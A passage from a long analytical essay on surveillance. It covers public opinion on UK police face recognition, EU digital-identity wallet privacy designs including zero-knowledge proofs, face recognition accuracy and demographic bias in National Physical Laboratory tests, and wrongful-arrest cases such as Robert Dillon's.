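Daniel Solove, a privacy law professor, replies that the "nothing to hide" argument rests on the mistaken view that privacy is about hiding bad things. His *Why Privacy Matters Even if You Have 'Nothing to Hide'* quotes a reader of his blog who asked whether people with nothing to hide would agree to be photographed naked and let their neighbours see the picture. It also cites a Friedrich Dürrenmatt novella in which an apparently innocent man asks a mock court what his crime will be, and the prosecutor answers that "a crime can always be found". Solove also objects that the argument leaves out the damage to free speech and association, according to *Nothing to hide argument flawed* (2011), a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

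Solove thinks that Kafka's *The Trial* describes many of these problems better than Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Kafka's character faces a bureaucracy that makes decisions about him using information he can't see or correct. Officials can combine harmless facts, reuse them or draw the wrong conclusion from them, even if the person has nothing to hide.

This defeats the simple version of "nothing to hide". The careful version is stronger, because most of the harms in Solove's account come from information that somebody keeps, and immediate deletion leaves nothing to combine or reuse. A passer-by who matches nobody therefore loses very little privacy, provided the data really is deleted.

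But the careful version covers only that passer-by, not someone the system wrongly matches or someone on the watchlist for a poor reason. Liberty reports that hundreds of children, some as young as 12, have been on watchlists, and that police could not say exactly how many or why. Nor does it cover retrospective searches, central contact-tracing databases or digital ID systems that log each use, all of which depend on stored records. Solove's reply is strongest against these uses.

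### What the public thinks

Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, says the public is "firmly on our side" and that around 80 per cent of Londoners support live face recognition. The force's statement does not include the survey question or describe the sample. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) is much better documented. Researchers drew a random sample from a panel representing England and Wales and surveyed 3,920 people aged 16 and over in January 2025. They asked how far people supported or opposed "the use of facial recognition technology in policing". Sixty-four per cent supported it, with a sampling error of about two percentage points, and 11 per cent opposed it. Only 14 per cent of respondents were strongly in favour, and only a quarter had heard more than a little about police use of the technology.

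The survey's headline figures for particular uses are higher, but they include people who answered "sometimes acceptable". This makes a large difference:

| Police use | At least sometimes acceptable | Always or usually acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective search for a suspect | 97% | 81% |
| Live search for suspects | 88% | 59% |
| Officer photographing someone to identify them | 84% | 50% |

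The descriptions people read before answering were also fairly favorable to the police. In the live scenario, an officer reviews the match before approaching anyone. In the phone scenario, the officer has reasonable grounds for the stop. Neither scenario includes a false match or the number of people who might be on the watchlist.

Even so, the broad result is probably sound. POST says that independent research, including King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, found similar levels of support. That study surveyed over 2,000 adults in June 2025 in partnership with Liberty, which had no reason to exaggerate support.

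People can also support the technology without trusting those who use it. In a January 2026 survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales, reported by Policing Insight, almost 80 per cent were comfortable with police searching for people on watchlists, but only about 55 per cent trusted the police to use face recognition. In an Opinium poll of 2,000 British adults for a biometrics company, reported in GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*, 54 per cent thought people who had committed no crime should not worry and 57 per cent saw the technology as a step towards a surveillance state, so at least 11 per cent held both views. In the Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026), most of the 36 Londoners who took part wanted the police to use more technology, with conditions.

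National averages hide differences between groups. In the Home Office survey, white people and those over 55 were more likely to support police use, while Black people and those under 35 were more likely to oppose it. Support was 81 per cent among people who trusted the police completely and 30 per cent among those who did not trust them at all. The survey included only 207 Black respondents, even though the researchers recruited extra people from ethnic minorities, and that is too few to show much about differences among them. The Home Office later held a public dialogue with under-represented groups and published the findings alongside its plans for legislation in November 2026. Such discussions are better than surveys for learning why people object, but they cannot show how many do.

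Opinion on the other systems has depended heavily on when people were asked. Altmann, Milsom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 people in five Western countries early in the pandemic for *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19* (2020). About three quarters said they would probably or definitely install a tracing app, though their answers did not commit them to doing so. On digital ID, the research organisation More in Common found 53 per cent of Britons in favour and 19 per cent against in June 2025. Just after the government announced its compulsory scheme that September, 31 per cent were in favour and 45 per cent against.

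### What a majority can justify

Majority support matters because these systems cost public money and trade privacy against safety, which reasonable people weigh differently. In a democracy, voters and their representatives should usually decide such questions, and a ban that most people oppose also needs a good explanation. If everyone faced the same small chance of a mistaken stop, and most people thought that risk worth accepting to catch violent offenders, their support would be a strong argument for the cameras.

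The argument is weaker when most of the people who accept the intrusion will never experience it. In the Home Office survey, 45 per cent said live recognition was always acceptable in high-crime areas, but 14 per cent said so of low-crime areas, and 37 per cent accepted it on residential streets. Some respondents presumably live in high-crime areas and want more protection there. Others may be approving cameras that they expect to point at somebody else, and the survey cannot separate the two groups. Rights such as the right to private life exist partly to protect people from intrusions that others approve, so majority support cannot make a disproportionate interference lawful.

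Bambauer makes a serious argument that a ban may harm the minorities it is meant to protect. Poor Black neighbourhoods in the United States suffer from harsh policing, but also from serious crimes that the police fail to solve, and Black Americans have long regarded protection from crime as a civil rights issue. A government that relies on this argument has to show that those neighbourhoods become safer and that people stopped by mistake get a quick remedy. It should also ask the residents, since a national poll mostly records the views of people who live elsewhere.

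## The case for limited use under technical and legal safeguards

Some lawyers, regulators and cryptographers support limited use of these systems instead of a ban or wide deployment. They argue that whether a system is a surveillance tool depends on how engineers build it and what the law lets its operators do. Two digital IDs can look identical to their users even if one gives the government a log of every purchase and the other gives it no data. The lawyers concentrate on who may use a system and for what, while the cryptographers prefer to build systems that never produce the sensitive data.

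### Legal limits on police use

JUSTICE (2026), a British law-reform charity, wants Parliament to forbid police use of face recognition and similar tools except where a statute specifically allows it. Police could use them only to prevent or detect serious harm, not breaches of a council order against nuisance behaviour. They would need reasonable suspicion specific to each deployment, and independent permission in advance for the riskiest uses, such as live recognition. They would also have to publish registers of deployments and figures on the software's performance across demographic groups. An oversight body could investigate forces, compel them to provide information and seek injunctions against them.

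A group of academics led from Northumbria University would go further and make unauthorised use a crime. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, model their proposal on the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which makes certain kinds of surveillance an offence unless officials follow its rules. The riskiest activities would need approval from an independent regulator and previously certified technology. In interviews with officers, the group found a worrying susceptibility to "snake oil", with vendors repackaging basic tools as bespoke AI, which suggests why certification matters. The same rules would apply to supermarkets and other private bodies that do police-like work.

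Gikay (2026), a law lecturer at Brunel University, defends a more permissive version in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*. The proposal would keep the police's internal approval process for most deployments, add independent approval for specified ones, and give people a single place to complain and seek redress. Gikay argues that bans and moratoria would have prevented more than 900 arrests of wanted people in London in a single year, and would have stopped anyone from gathering the evidence needed to write good rules. But outsiders can learn from police deployments only if forces publish enough about them, so the point about evidence also supports the reporting duties JUSTICE proposes.

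All these proposals rely on officials obeying rules and on somebody catching them when they don't. With face recognition there is little alternative, because people can't change their faces from day to day. A phone, however, can present a different number each time. Decentralised contact-tracing apps did this with Bluetooth codes, and the European Union is trying to do it with identity documents.

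### Proving an age with the EU wallet

The 2024 EU regulation behind the digital identity wallet makes it free of charge and voluntary for the user. The regulation says that the wallet's technical framework must not let issuers or anyone else track or link a person's transactions after issuing a credential, unless the user explicitly authorises it. Where a service does not need to know who someone is, the framework must also enable techniques that ensure unlinkability, meaning that those who see two uses of a credential cannot tie them to the same person. (The English text required "unlikeability" until a correction in April 2025.)

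The wallet mainly uses selective disclosure to prove to a shop that a customer is over 18. This method relies on what ETSI, a European standards body, calls salted attribute hashes.

The state agency that issues the credential first lists the holder's attributes, such as name, birth date and nationality, with a separate entry recording that the holder is over 18. It adds a long random number, called a salt, to each entry. It then runs each entry and its salt through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse. For an entry *v* with salt *s*, the result is *h* = H(*s*, *v*). The agency signs the list of hashes, along with an expiry date and a public key belonging to the holder's phone. The wallet stores the signed list, the entries and the salts.

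The shop's reader requests proof of age and sends a fresh random number. If the customer agrees, the wallet sends the signed list of hashes and just one entry, "over 18: yes", with its salt. The phone also signs the random number with a private key that never leaves the device, which shows that nobody has copied the credential to another phone. The reader hashes the entry with its salt, checks that the result is in the list, and verifies the agency's signature with the agency's published key. If the customer had changed the entry, its hash would not be in the list, and if they had changed the list, the signature would be invalid.

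The salts stop the shop from guessing what it has not been shown. A century contains only about 36,500 birth dates, so without salts the shop could hash every one almost instantly and check which result was in the list.

The shop therefore learns that the customer is over 18, which agency certified this and when the credential expires, but not the customer's name or birth date. The agency learns nothing about the visit, because the shop can check the signature without contacting it.

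However, Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026), in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet*, call digital signatures "great for security, but bad for privacy". The shop also receives the signature, a number more than a hundred digits long that no other credential shares. If the customer comes back a week later with the same credential, the wallet sends the same signature and hashes, so the shop can tell that this is the same person. Two shops can compare their records to find the customers they share. The agency knows whose credential carries that signature, so if a shop passes it on, the agency can tell who made the visits.

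This may matter little in a corner shop, where staff recognise their regulars and most people pay by card, but it matters much more on a website that people visit anonymously. A site that was supposed to learn only that its visitors are adults would get a permanent number for each of them, and a government that obtained the site's records could find out who they are.

### Single-use credentials and zero-knowledge proofs

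The simplest remedy is to use each credential once. The agency issues a batch of, say, 30 credentials with the same attributes but different salts, keys and signatures, and the wallet discards each one after showing it. The shop can then no longer link two visits by their signatures, even if it compares records with another shop.

The agency still knows that it issued all 30 to the same person. If the agency keeps a list of the signatures and a shop shares the ones it has received, the two can identify the customer. Lehmann, a cryptographer at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, says in a separate presentation that this design cannot prevent such collusion. Batches also create more work, since phones must manage many keys and agencies must issue, replace and sometimes cancel many credentials for each person.

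A zero-knowledge proof solves the problem differently, by letting one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Schnorr's protocol, from the late 1980s, is a simple example. The prover has a secret number *x* and has published *y* = *g*^*x*, using a number system in which nobody can feasibly work out *x* from *y*. To show that they know *x*, the prover picks a random number *r* and sends *t* = *g*^*r*. The verifier replies with a random challenge *c*. The prover answers with *s* = *r* + *cx*, and the verifier checks that *g*^*s* = *t* · *y*^*c*.

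A cheat who doesn't know *x* could prepare an answer to one particular challenge, but would almost certainly receive a different one. The verifier learns nothing about *x* from the prover's answer, because the random *r* disguises it. In fact, anyone could produce three numbers that satisfy the equation by choosing *s* and *c* first and then working out *t*. The exchange is convincing only because the prover had to commit to *t* before seeing the challenge.

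A wallet can prove that a customer holds an "over 18" credential signed by the agency without showing the shop the original signature. With a type of signature called BBS, the wallet scrambles the signature using fresh random numbers and proves that the original is valid. The shop receives a different proof at every visit, so even if it sends all its records to the agency, they cannot work out from the proofs which customer came in. Cryptographers call these anonymous credentials. Some versions don't need a separate "over 18" entry, because the wallet can prove that a hidden birth date is early enough.

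The proof still reveals who issued the credential, because the shop needs the issuer's public key to check the proof. That can disclose a customer's nationality or university. Flamini and colleagues have a method that shows only that the issuer is one of those the shop trusts. For 64 issuers, more than twice the number of EU member states, it adds less than five kilobytes.

Ordinary phones make this harder. The secure chip that stops people from copying a credential can produce only a standard type of signature that wasn't designed for zero-knowledge proofs. Flamini and colleagues roughly estimate that a BBS proof would take 10 milliseconds and one kilobyte if the chips supported suitable signatures. With today's chips it takes about 350 milliseconds, or about 400 milliseconds and 300 kilobytes if the agency also keeps its existing type of signature, though few people at a till would notice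 the extra time.

### What the wallet rules require

As of late 2026, EU rules require selective disclosure but not zero-knowledge proofs. *Annex 2* of the wallet's technical specification requires wallets to support selective disclosure. The binding standards come from the European Commission's implementing regulations. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, those standards do not achieve unlinkability. The EDPS's *Digital identity wallets* (2025) describes single-use batches as a possible way to reduce this problem. Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0* reports that the July 2026 version of the specification added shared tests for wallets and refined how they connect to one another. The article's list of changes includes no requirement to use zero-knowledge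 proofs.

Cryptographers have criticised this design since its early drafts. In an open response, *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity's ARF*, they wrote that they saw no way to make it meet all the regulation's privacy requirements, and called for a larger redesign. Lehmann's presentation states that the current solution does not satisfy the law. If that is right, the EU has passed a legal safeguard that its own technical rules fail to deliver. In its comments on zero-knowledge proofs, *Response to ARF Discussion topics*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) recommends clearly separating transactions in which users must identify themselves from those in which they must not.

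The Commission's reported reasons for not adopting zero-knowledge proofs are that current phones are poorly suited to them, the technology is immature, and no standards exist. Flamini and colleagues add that security rules for national identity credentials allow only approved cryptographic methods, and zero-knowledge proofs are not among them. They also concede that people usually need such credentials for tasks like opening a bank account, where the bank has to identify them anyway. They would therefore start with age checks, where privacy matters more and the security requirements are lower.

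The EU has already begun to do that in a separate app for proving age online, built to the same specifications as the wallet. The developers' roadmap, *EU Age Verification Solution*, lists zero-knowledge proofs for Android phones in January 2026 and for iPhones in July. With the technology released on both, it is hard to keep calling it too immature for phones. The lack of standards is a better excuse, since ETSI was still developing one for the wallet in June.

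The EDPS thought the wallet should have strong privacy technology from the start, even if that delayed it. The wallet was delayed anyway. Member states had until 24 December 2026 to provide wallets, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had done so and the other 24 would miss the deadline. At the start of December, a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet it, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The two counts may differ because a country can release an app before it is certified. The Commission was still working out the certification requirements, and Latvia was still arranging to buy its wallet. Neither cause involves zero-knowledge proofs, but the extra months give the Commission time to reconsider the proofs.

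### Checking whether a credential is still valid

A shop may also need to check whether a credential has been cancelled, for example because its owner lost their phone. If the shop asks the issuer about that one credential, the issuer can log the visit, much as a central login service would.

Issuers can avoid this by publishing one long list that gives the status of many credentials at once. A shop that downloads the whole list doesn't reveal which entry it is checking. But the credential must then include its position in the list, which is another unique number that shops could use to recognise a customer. Single-use credentials solve that problem, but each credential in the batch needs its own entry.

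Alternatively, issuers can make credentials expire so quickly that nobody needs to check whether they have been cancelled. The phone has to collect new ones regularly, so the issuer learns that somebody is using the wallet but not where. Some researchers would combine this with a zero-knowledge proof that the credential has not expired. The EDPS reports that researchers still regard cancelling credentials privately as a hard problem.

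Good cryptography also does not protect a customer from a shop that asks for a name when it needs only an age. EU law makes shops and websites register what data they intend to request. But when the EDPS wrote, each member state could decide whether they had to show the wallet that registration with each request. Without it, the wallet cannot easily alert the customer when a shop asks for more than it registered. The technical safeguard here depends on the legal one, because software can enforce limits on what a shop may ask only after somebody has set them.

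### Limits that a later government could remove

The civil-liberties groups' fear of what a later government might do applies to software as well as to statutes, because much of the wallet's design is easier to change than a law. The technical specification, *European Digital Identity Wallet Architecture and Reference Framework* (2025), has no legal force, and its drafters revise it often. In October 2025, it stopped requiring credentials to be tied to a particular phone and made this a recommendation instead. The Commission amended several of the binding implementing regulations in July 2026. Only the privacy clauses in the main regulation need new EU legislation to change. *The runtime challenge for EUDI Wallets*, by the app-security company Promon, points out that a phone's operating system can still change after the wallet is certified.

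The wallet's privacy limits might loosen. The app also carries a signed certificate proving that it is genuine, which could be used to track its owner, as a "super-cookie", if every website saw it. The designers therefore let only issuers see it. *The two EU Wallet Unit Attestations* (Verheul, 2026) lists opening it to some shops and websites among the possible solutions to problems with this arrangement. There may be good security reasons for doing so, but each such step would let more organisations recognise the phone.

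Defenders of technical limits can reply that removing a limit does not recover data that nobody collected. A government that inherits a digital ID wallet with no central log would have to change the software to start collecting data, and would then learn only what people do from that day on. The specification's drafters work in public, so outside experts would have a reasonable chance of noticing the change.

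How well this protects people's past activity depends on which design a country has used. With single-use credentials, a later government could demand the issuer's list of signatures and the shops' records, and match them. If both had kept their files, this would reveal years of visits, so people would still be relying on deletion rules. With zero-knowledge proofs, the same files would not identify anyone. Flamini and colleagues say this privacy would survive even quantum computers, which could help people forge proofs but could not identify those who had used genuine ones.

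However, Hartzog and Selinger worry that well-designed rules make surveillance seem normal. A proof that reveals only a person's age could make it easier for legislators to require such proofs on many more websites. Flamini and colleagues recommend age checks as the best place to introduce anonymous credentials, but add that "whether we want age proofs is a different story".

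## How often face recognition is wrong, and about whom

Police say live face recognition is almost never wrong, while campaigners have said that most of its alerts are false. Both have used accurate figures, but they divided the number of mistakes by different totals and often quoted different years. The error rate also depends on the system's match threshold and on whose face it scans, and a wrong match does serious harm only if officers believe it.

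### One count of mistakes, two error rates

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces in London and produced 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the false alert rate as 0.0003 per cent, or one for every 315,000 faces scanned, which is the risk to someone walking past the camera. As a share of alerts, the rate is about 1,500 times as high, at about 0.5 per cent, or one in 208. An officer who has received an alert needs to know this second rate.

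Even the higher rate is low only because so many people on the watchlist walked past. The cameras correctly identified someone on the list about once in every 1,500 faces. Suppose instead that only one passer-by in a million was on the list, and that the same software detected 90 per cent of them. A million faces would then produce an average of 0.9 correct alerts and, at the Met's rate, 3.2 false ones, so only about 22 per cent of alerts would be right.

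The share of alerts that are correct is *dw* / (*dw* + *f*(1 − *w*)), where *w* is the share of passers-by who are on the list, *d* is the share of those people the system detects, and *f* is the false-alert rate for everyone else. Throughout the table, *d* is 90 per cent and *f* is the Met's rate.

| People on the watchlist per million passers-by | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
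|---|---|---|---|
| 700 (close to the Met's experience) | 630 | 3.2 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 90 | 3.2 | 97% |
| 10 | 9 | 3.2 | 74% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 22% |

The problem of mostly false alerts arises when police take a long watchlist to a place that few of the people on it visit. It need not arise in a search for one missing child, because with only one face on the watchlist, the false-alert rate would be a tiny fraction of the Met's.

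*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces on London's railways. They had one false match, a rate no higher than the Met's, and made no arrests directly from face recognition.

The campaigners' figures mostly come from earlier years. Big Brother Watch once calculated that 85 per cent of all the matches the Met had recorded were false, but that figure is badly out of date as a description of today's cameras. The South West Londoner reports from deployment records that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025.

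The official count can still miss mistakes, because a false alert is counted only if somebody notices that it is false. Big Brother Watch's observers saw people trigger alerts without officers stopping them, and say the force sometimes recorded these matches as correct without further checks. Of the ten people behind the false alerts in the 2024–25 figures, officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for under five minutes. Shaun Thompson's much longer stop near London Bridge came before that period.

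Later figures look similar. The Metropolitan Police has since reported 12 false alerts in a year from more than three million faces, and one from almost half a million faces in a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon. Statewatch points out that the force had not released the full evaluation of the trial. The force said details would appear in its next annual report, due around October 2026.

None of these figures shows how many wanted people the cameras missed. To measure that, testers have to send people they know are on the watchlist past the cameras.

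### Why testers started comparing groups

Concern about bias grew after *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people by sex from photographs. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 35 per cent of the time and lighter-skinned men less than 1 per cent of the time. Recognising a face is a different task, but when NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019, many produced false matches in one-to-one comparisons 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. The gap varied greatly between developers.

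These results are now out of date because the software has changed so much. NIST still tests algorithms. In 2024, Biometric Update reported that Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on live face recognition for British police, called NIST's work helpful but limited because it does not include operational scenarios. For British police systems, the best public evidence comes from the National Physical Laboratory, which has tested several suppliers' software on the same group of volunteers.

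### The test of the national police database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office published that December, gives test results for the Cognitec software that British police forces use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. The laboratory added photographs of 401 volunteers, from acting and extras agencies and the police cadets, to about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It then searched this database using other pictures of the volunteers.

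In the 3,513 searches where the volunteer's photograph was in the database, the software ranked the right person first 3,510 times and second twice. On this measure, the software is almost perfect for every group.

The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers after removing their photographs, so any match above the threshold was false. The next table shows how often each group's searches produced a false match at different thresholds, and how often the software found the right person when their photograph had not been removed.

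| Threshold | Right person found | False match: white | False match: Asian | False match: Black | False match: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black person was more than 100 times as likely to return a false match as a search for a white person. That ratio is very imprecise because the white rate has a standard error as large as the rate itself, as one would expect if a single white volunteer had caused all of that group's false matches. At 0.70 the ratio is only about four to one, but far more searches return false matches and the gap in percentage points is much wider. Quoting only the ratio therefore makes the stricter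 0.80 threshold look worse, although it produces fewer false matches for everybody.

At 0.80, the false-match rate for Black people also differed greatly by sex, at 9.9 per cent for women and 0.4 per cent for men. Age mattered too, with a rate of 5.2 per cent for people in their twenties and 0.1 per cent for those over 41.

At a setting of 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the software missed 13 per cent of the Black volunteers in the database, 9 per cent of the white volunteers and 2 per cent of the Asian volunteers. Missing a suspect harms victims and the public, while a false match mainly harms an innocent person.

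When detectives search with a frame from a security camera, the innocent people at risk are usually those in the database who look like the suspect, and most false candidates come from the same demographic group as the person in the frame. The laboratory estimated who the false candidates would be if the demographics of the people police searched for matched national arrest figures. Black women were about 1 per cent of those arrests, but at a threshold of 0.70 they made up 9 per cent of the false top candidates. White men were 69 per cent of the arrests and 29 per cent of the false top candidates. The test database exaggerates this effect because it has as many Black women as white men, and the real one presumably does not. The laboratory also found that the choice of whom to search for can affect the demographic mix of false candidates more than bias in the algorithm does.

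In other ways, the test makes face recognition look more accurate than it would be in real use. The Police National Database has roughly 90 times as many photographs as the test database, so there are many more lookalikes to find. A threshold that gave a false match in 0.2 per cent of test searches might give one in about a sixth of real searches, if the comparisons were independent. The test pictures were also mostly sharp and well lit, unlike much security-camera footage.

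### Why police chiefs lowered the threshold again

Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, citing internal documents, that the chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent.

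This fall is hard to interpret as evidence for the lower threshold, because the reported figures do not separate correct matches from wrong ones. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 per cent of the correct matches. Real searches may well lose more, because blurred pictures get lower scores. The chiefs' council has shown that the stricter setting was inconvenient, but not how many offenders it caused police to miss. It could settle the question by checking how many of the extra leads from the lower threshold identified the right person.

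The council and the Home Office would not say which threshold forces now use. The Home Office replied to the findings by pointing to the trained officers who review every result, and to a new algorithm.

Idemia's new algorithm did better than Cognitec's on the same volunteers. The National Physical Laboratory found a range of thresholds at which it made no errors for any group. Outside that range, some gaps appeared. At a very strict setting, the software found 97 per cent of Asian volunteers, 95 per cent of white ones and 92.5 per cent of Black ones. At a lenient setting, differences in false matches between ethnic groups were not statistically significant, though people in their twenties had more false matches than those over 41. So face recognition does not have to produce an ethnic gap as severe as the one in Cognitec's results.

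The Home Office planned to begin operational testing of the new algorithm in early 2026. But Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in November 2026 police inspectors still described an algorithm that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Either forces were still using the old software when the inspectors visited, or the new software performs worse on real footage than in the laboratory.

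### Live cameras and the Essex pause

The Met and South Wales Police use NEC software for live face recognition. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested it for the Met, and Biometric Update reports that false matches rose at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56 and affected Black people significantly more often. South Wales usually uses 0.62, but no law or formal policy sets the threshold. Chiswick has suggested that police could lower it in an emergency such as a terrorist attack, which would make the imbalance more likely when officers are frightened and rushed.

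Essex Police use a different supplier, Corsight. The force said it would set its threshold at 0.6 or above to treat groups equally, but that figure came from the test of NEC's software, according to criticism by Big Brother Watch reported in Biometric Update. Each developer has its own scale, so 0.6 may not have the same effect in Corsight's software as in NEC's.

University of Cambridge researchers then tested the Essex system and found that it was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups. Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force had paused its deployments. A gap like this can be unfair even if every identification is correct, because a wanted Black person is more likely to be caught than a wanted white person.

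The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (March 2026) tested Corsight's software on video of volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff in 2022, usually ten times each. At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software recognised them on 89 per cent of their walks. The laboratory estimated that a watchlist of 18,000 would produce one false alert for every 5,700 passers-by, and a watchlist of 1,800 would produce one for every 57,000.

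At that threshold the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups and called the system equitable. This is weak evidence of equity, because only three volunteers triggered false alerts, two of them Black and one Asian, which is too few to reveal any but a very large difference. The laboratory counts any gap that is not statistically significant as equitable, so a small test is easier to pass than a large one. At lower thresholds the system made more mistakes, and the gap was clear. At a threshold of 50, with the full test list of 180,000, the false-alert rate was 1.7 per cent for Black volunteers, 0.2 per cent for Asian volunteers and zero for white volunteers.

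The College of Policing suggests that false alerts should affect fewer than one passer-by in 1,000 in most deployments. With a list of 18,000 and a threshold of 50, Corsight's software meets that standard on average, at about one in 1,900. The estimate for Black women is one in 375, which does not meet the standard, and a force that checked only the average would miss this.

The laboratory's detection figures differed in the same direction as the Cambridge result, though the difference was not significant at 55. The software recognised Black men on 94 per cent of their walks and white men on 86 per cent. Part of the gap may be luck, since more of the Black volunteers attended on the day when the cameras worked best.

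Essex revised its policies, updated its software and was ready to resume by 20 March, according to Big Brother Watch's *BBC* (2026). ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) summarises a later evaluation, which covered 22 deployments, 353,000 faces and 173 alerts at a threshold of 55 and found no false positives. Based on the volunteer test, even a list of 1,800 people should have produced about six false alerts. Essex may have used shorter lists, or the laboratory's estimate may have been too high, since it rests on seven false alerts. Officers intervened only 143 times, so the finding of no false positives also depends on the alerts they did not follow up.

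### Are eight out of ten enough to show a difference?

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in 2024–25 were for Black people. The force replies in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) that the sample is very small and any demographic imbalance is "not statistically significant".

A result is conventionally called statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. Whether this result is significant depends on *q*, the share of scanned faces that belonged to Black people. If everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, the probability that at least eight of ten false alerts would be for Black people is 45*q*^8(1 − *q*)^2 + 10*q*^9(1 − *q*) + *q*^10.

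Black people made up about 13.5 per cent of London's population at the 2021 census, and with that share the probability is roughly 1 in 260,000. The police do not spread their cameras evenly, so a fairer test uses the share in Lewisham, the borough where it is highest, at about 27 per cent. The probability is then still only about 1 in 1,400. The stricter version of the test, which allows for an imbalance in either direction, also gives a significant result unless Black people made up more than about 44 per cent of everyone scanned. Crowds differ from resident populations, but a share that high is unlikely across a whole year of deployments.

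If 27 per cent of the faces were Black, the false-alert rate was about one in 106,000 for Black people and one in 1.1 million for everyone else. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of the gap, but enough to suggest that there probably is one. So the Met's claim looks wrong, unless it has figures showing that the crowds were very different from the surrounding boroughs.

This does not prove the software is biased. False matches are mostly between people of the same ethnic group, so a watchlist that was disproportionately Black would produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the algorithm treated everyone alike. A mistaken stop does much the same harm under either explanation, but the Met could distinguish the two by publishing the ethnic make-up of its watchlists.

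### How a lead becomes an arrest

Police forces generally tell officers to treat a retrospective match as a lead to investigate, not as evidence of guilt. The British inspectors found that some investigators did not know this. Some acted without making enough further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. Others uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. These findings undermine the Home Office's assurance that human review will catch the software's mistakes.

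In the United States, officers have often checked a match by showing the suspect's photograph to a witness. This check is much weaker than it seems, because the software searches millions of faces for the one most like the culprit's, so a wrong match is likely to be a lookalike. An officer then puts that person's photograph beside several others, chosen because they resemble the suspect, not the culprit. The innocent lookalike will usually be the closest of them to the face the witness remembers. If the witness picks that photograph, the police appear to have two independent identifications, but the witness has largely repeated the software's mistake. Bambauer misses this problem by comparing software and eyewitnesses as alternatives, when police often use one to confirm the other.

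Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams after a face recognition match followed by a photo lineup, and held him for about 30 hours. Detroit now forbids arrests based only on that evidence.

### Robert Dillon and the "93 per cent" match

In June 2026, Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber in his fifties from Fort Myers, Florida, sued the police who had him arrested for allegedly trying to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. This account comes from his complaint, ACLU of Florida's *Robert Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), so it gives only his side, and no court has yet decided the case.

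Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The officer who collected the restaurant's security footage did so by photographing the computer screen with a phone. The man's face was small, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The manager told the lead investigator that the man was a regular customer she had seen several times.

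The investigator circulated the pictures to nearby forces. A sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office submitted them to FACES, a Florida system that held more than 38.5 million mugshots and driving licence photographs in 2022. According to the investigator's notes, the sergeant reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". That figure was a similarity score, not the probability that the pictures showed the same man. The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not say how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

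The investigator phoned Dillon the same day and said he was convinced that Dillon was the man in the video. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, only passed the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. He agreed to cooperate with his local police. He then called the Jacksonville Beach police, and the person who answered said the investigator's call sounded like a scam.

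In January 2024 the investigator had an analyst search automatic number-plate camera records for Dillon's two vehicles. The cameras had not recorded either one in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. Dillon could have travelled another way, but the result should have prompted more questions. The manager's description of a regular customer should have done so too, since it hardly fits a man who lives 300 miles away.

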